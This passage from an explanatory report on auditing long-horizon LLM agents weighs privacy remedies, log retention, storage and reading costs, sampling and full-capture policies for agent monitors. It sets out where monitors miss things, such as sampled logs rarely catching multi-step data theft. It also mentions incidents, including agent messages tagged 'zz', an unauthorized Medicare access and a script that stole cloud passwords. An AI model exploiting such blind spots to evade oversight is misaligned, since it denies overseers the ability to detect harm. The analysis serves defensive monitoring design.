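The conflict arises when investigators need to answer a question that nobody anticipated. METR's investigators could find messages on the agents' board because many began with "zz", a detail that no one would have listed as a necessary field. The company has to choose how much data about people to keep for questions it can't yet predict.

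### What the remedies cost the monitor

One remedy is to store a hash of a sensitive text in the log, with a pointer to the full text in a store that fewer people can read. An auditor can use the hash to check whether a text they already have is the one recorded, but can't read an unknown text from it. Suppose the log contains only hashes of email recipients. An auditor with a complete list of the company's 3,000 addresses can hash each one and compare the results with the log. If an entry matches none of them, the email went outside the company, which is enough to show a violation. The auditor can find out where it went only by guessing addresses and testing them. A monitor can't search a hash of an email's body for confidential information.

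A plain hash also gives little protection to a value that is easy to guess. There are only a billion nine-digit identity numbers, and an ordinary computer could hash them all in minutes to find the match. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests using keyed hashes for identifiers, so that nobody can compute the hashes without a secret key. An outside auditor then needs the key, or help from whoever has it, to check whether a suspected address matches a recorded hash.

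Redaction removes a field before the system signs the record. In Emirdag's design, each removal leaves a receipt that lists the field, the policy behind the removal, the time and a hash of the original value. The receipt shows an auditor that the field existed and that the operator removed it, whereas a blank could also mean that the system never recorded it. Anyone who later obtains the original value can check it against the hash. But because the hashes are plain, someone could easily recover a short identity number by hashing every possible number until one matches.

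The operator decides what to redact, so it could remove an embarrassing recipient under a policy that permits redacting email addresses. The design requires at least one receipt in every record of a payment, a credit decision or access to regulated data. Any receipt satisfies this rule, so a record with the customer's name removed but her account number left in would pass. These records could therefore still contain raw personal data, although Emirdag argues that the rule means they never will.

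An organization can also split access, so that people who routinely read the log need someone else's approval to open the full text. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a stronger version, a national identity system that splits the link between an agent and its owner across two public agencies. Identifying the owner requires a separate legal order to each agency. This makes casual surveillance difficult, but a live monitor can't wait for two legal orders before deciding whether to stop an email.

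Deleting records after a fixed period limits how much an intruder can steal, but some incidents come to light late. OpenAI learned of the Medicare access between 44 and 74 days after it happened. Under a 30-day limit, any transcript of the access would have been deleted by then. Keeping records for six months would have been long enough for every incident described earlier, but those incidents don't include any that went undiscovered.

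If an agent saves a fact in its long-term memory and acts on it a year later, an auditor needs the original conversation to find out where the fact came from. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends keeping such conversations for as long as the memory exists. Emirdag's draft has labels for retention periods of one to seven years, yet it does not allow the outside custodian to delete any record. It also leaves the custodian to handle requests for erasure. An operator can partly avoid this conflict by keeping personal data outside the permanent chain, so that deleting the data leaves only a hash.

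### Storage is cheap and reading is not

If a company has 1,000 agents that each take 500 actions a day, it generates 500,000 records a day. At 20 kilobytes each, enough for the full text of many tool calls, the records take up 10 gigabytes a day. At 1 kilobyte each, enough for a few fields, hashes and pointers, they take up 0.5 gigabytes a day.

The costs below assume four bytes per token, storage at 2 cents per gigabyte a month, and $1 for a model to read a million tokens. Actual prices vary widely.

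| | 20 kB per record | 1 kB per record |
|---|---|---|
| New data per day | 10 GB | 0.5 GB |
| Data after six months | 1,830 GB | 92 GB |
| Monthly storage cost at that point | $37 | $2 |
| Cost for a model to read one day's records | $2,500 | $125 |

On these assumptions, storing even the full text costs almost nothing, so storage cost is a weak reason to record less. Having a model read everything would cost about $75,000 a month. A company that can afford to keep complete logs may therefore be unable to monitor them closely, which would lead to the "recorded but unread" delays seen at OpenAI and AISI.

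Screenshots are a more serious storage problem. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that 1,000 recorded steps take up about half a megabyte as short text records, and between hundreds of megabytes and several gigabytes with full screenshots. At 500 megabytes per 1,000 steps, the company in the example would store 250 gigabytes a day. It can't count on retrieving a screen later instead, because the page may have changed. Cropping the images or storing only the parts that changed would save space but could lose something an investigator needs.

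Writing the records takes very little time. The same paper measured a test program over 20,000 recorded steps. Records averaged 524 bytes, and most types added a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds each. Recording how the harness had shortened a conversation took longer, at 81.6 microseconds. Even at that rate, 500 records a day would delay an agent by only about 0.04 seconds a day. The measurements cover simple checks and short records, so they exclude the time a model would take to inspect the text.

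Leaving small fields out of a record can make a monitor much less accurate. The paper cites an experiment in which a monitor checked existing records of agents' runs against general rules. It caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3 percent of harmless runs, because the records lacked approvals and times, which take up a few dozen bytes.

### Sampling and rare events

A company could save money by recording only a random share of its agents' actions. If it records each action with probability $p$, the chance of recording at least one of $k$ harmful actions is

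$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Sampling lowers the maximum detection rate described earlier, and a better monitor can't raise it. With a 10 percent sample, a single harmful action has a 10 percent chance of being recorded, and ten harmful actions have a 65 percent chance of leaving at least one record. With a 1 percent sample, it takes 230 harmful actions to reach a 90 percent chance of recording at least one.

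The result is worse if the harm is visible only from several actions together. If an auditor needs all three steps of a data theft to recognize it, a random 10 percent sample of individual actions would capture all three in only one of every 1,000 thefts. Recording every step of a random 10 percent of runs would capture the whole theft one time in ten, provided all three steps belonged to the same run. A system that blocks leaks may need even more complete records. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites work on stored agent memories in which blocking the measured leaks required recording 75 to 90 percent of the links between entries and their sources.

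Sampling works well for common problems. In the example above, a 1 percent sample contains 5,000 actions a day. If 5 percent of actions contain a routine error, the company can estimate that rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. But the company can't use the same sample to support a claim that no agent ever emailed a competitor.

Sampling what a monitor reads does less damage than sampling what the system records. The company could keep all 10 gigabytes, pay $25 a day for a model to read 1 percent of them, and examine the rest if something went wrong. The model would miss just as many rare events at the time, but an investigator could still find them later. This arrangement raises a privacy objection because the company would keep a lot of personal data that it doesn't expect anyone to read.

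### Full capture or consequential actions only

People who want full capture by default argue that nobody can tell in advance which records will matter or recreate missing ones afterwards. The auditability principle tends to support this view. Zhao cites a draft roadmap for trustworthy agents that advises operators to log all interactions, but wants to qualify that advice. Under Zhao's proposal, a second system would record each class of consequential action, keeping only the fields needed for a decision and limiting access and retention.

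Emirdag's design requires records only for material actions, such as payments. This exposes fewer people's data and leaves a log short enough to read. If 5 of each agent's 500 daily actions were material, the company in the example would have 5,000 records a day, and a model could read them all in full for $25.

Recording only material actions is difficult because somebody must first recognize which actions are consequential. The script that turned a spreadsheet into a PDF also stole the user's cloud passwords. A harness that recorded only material actions would probably have treated the command as a routine file conversion and kept no record of it. Emirdag recommends counting any action with consequences outside the system as material. That would cover an upload if the harness detected it, but in this case the harness detected only that the script had succeeded.

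Full capture is easiest to defend in tests like those at OpenAI and AISI, where the operator expects surprises, needs the transcripts anyway and should have little customer data in them. The case for limits is stronger when an agent handles medical records or works alongside an employee all day. Many companies could combine the two by keeping a short record of every action for six months and the full text for 30 days, or longer if a monitor flags the run. In the storage example, this would take up about 390 gigabytes instead of 1,830. If an incident was discovered on day 60 and no monitor had flagged the run, the short records could still show which agent had contacted which service and when, but the user's request and the agent's reasoning would have been deleted.
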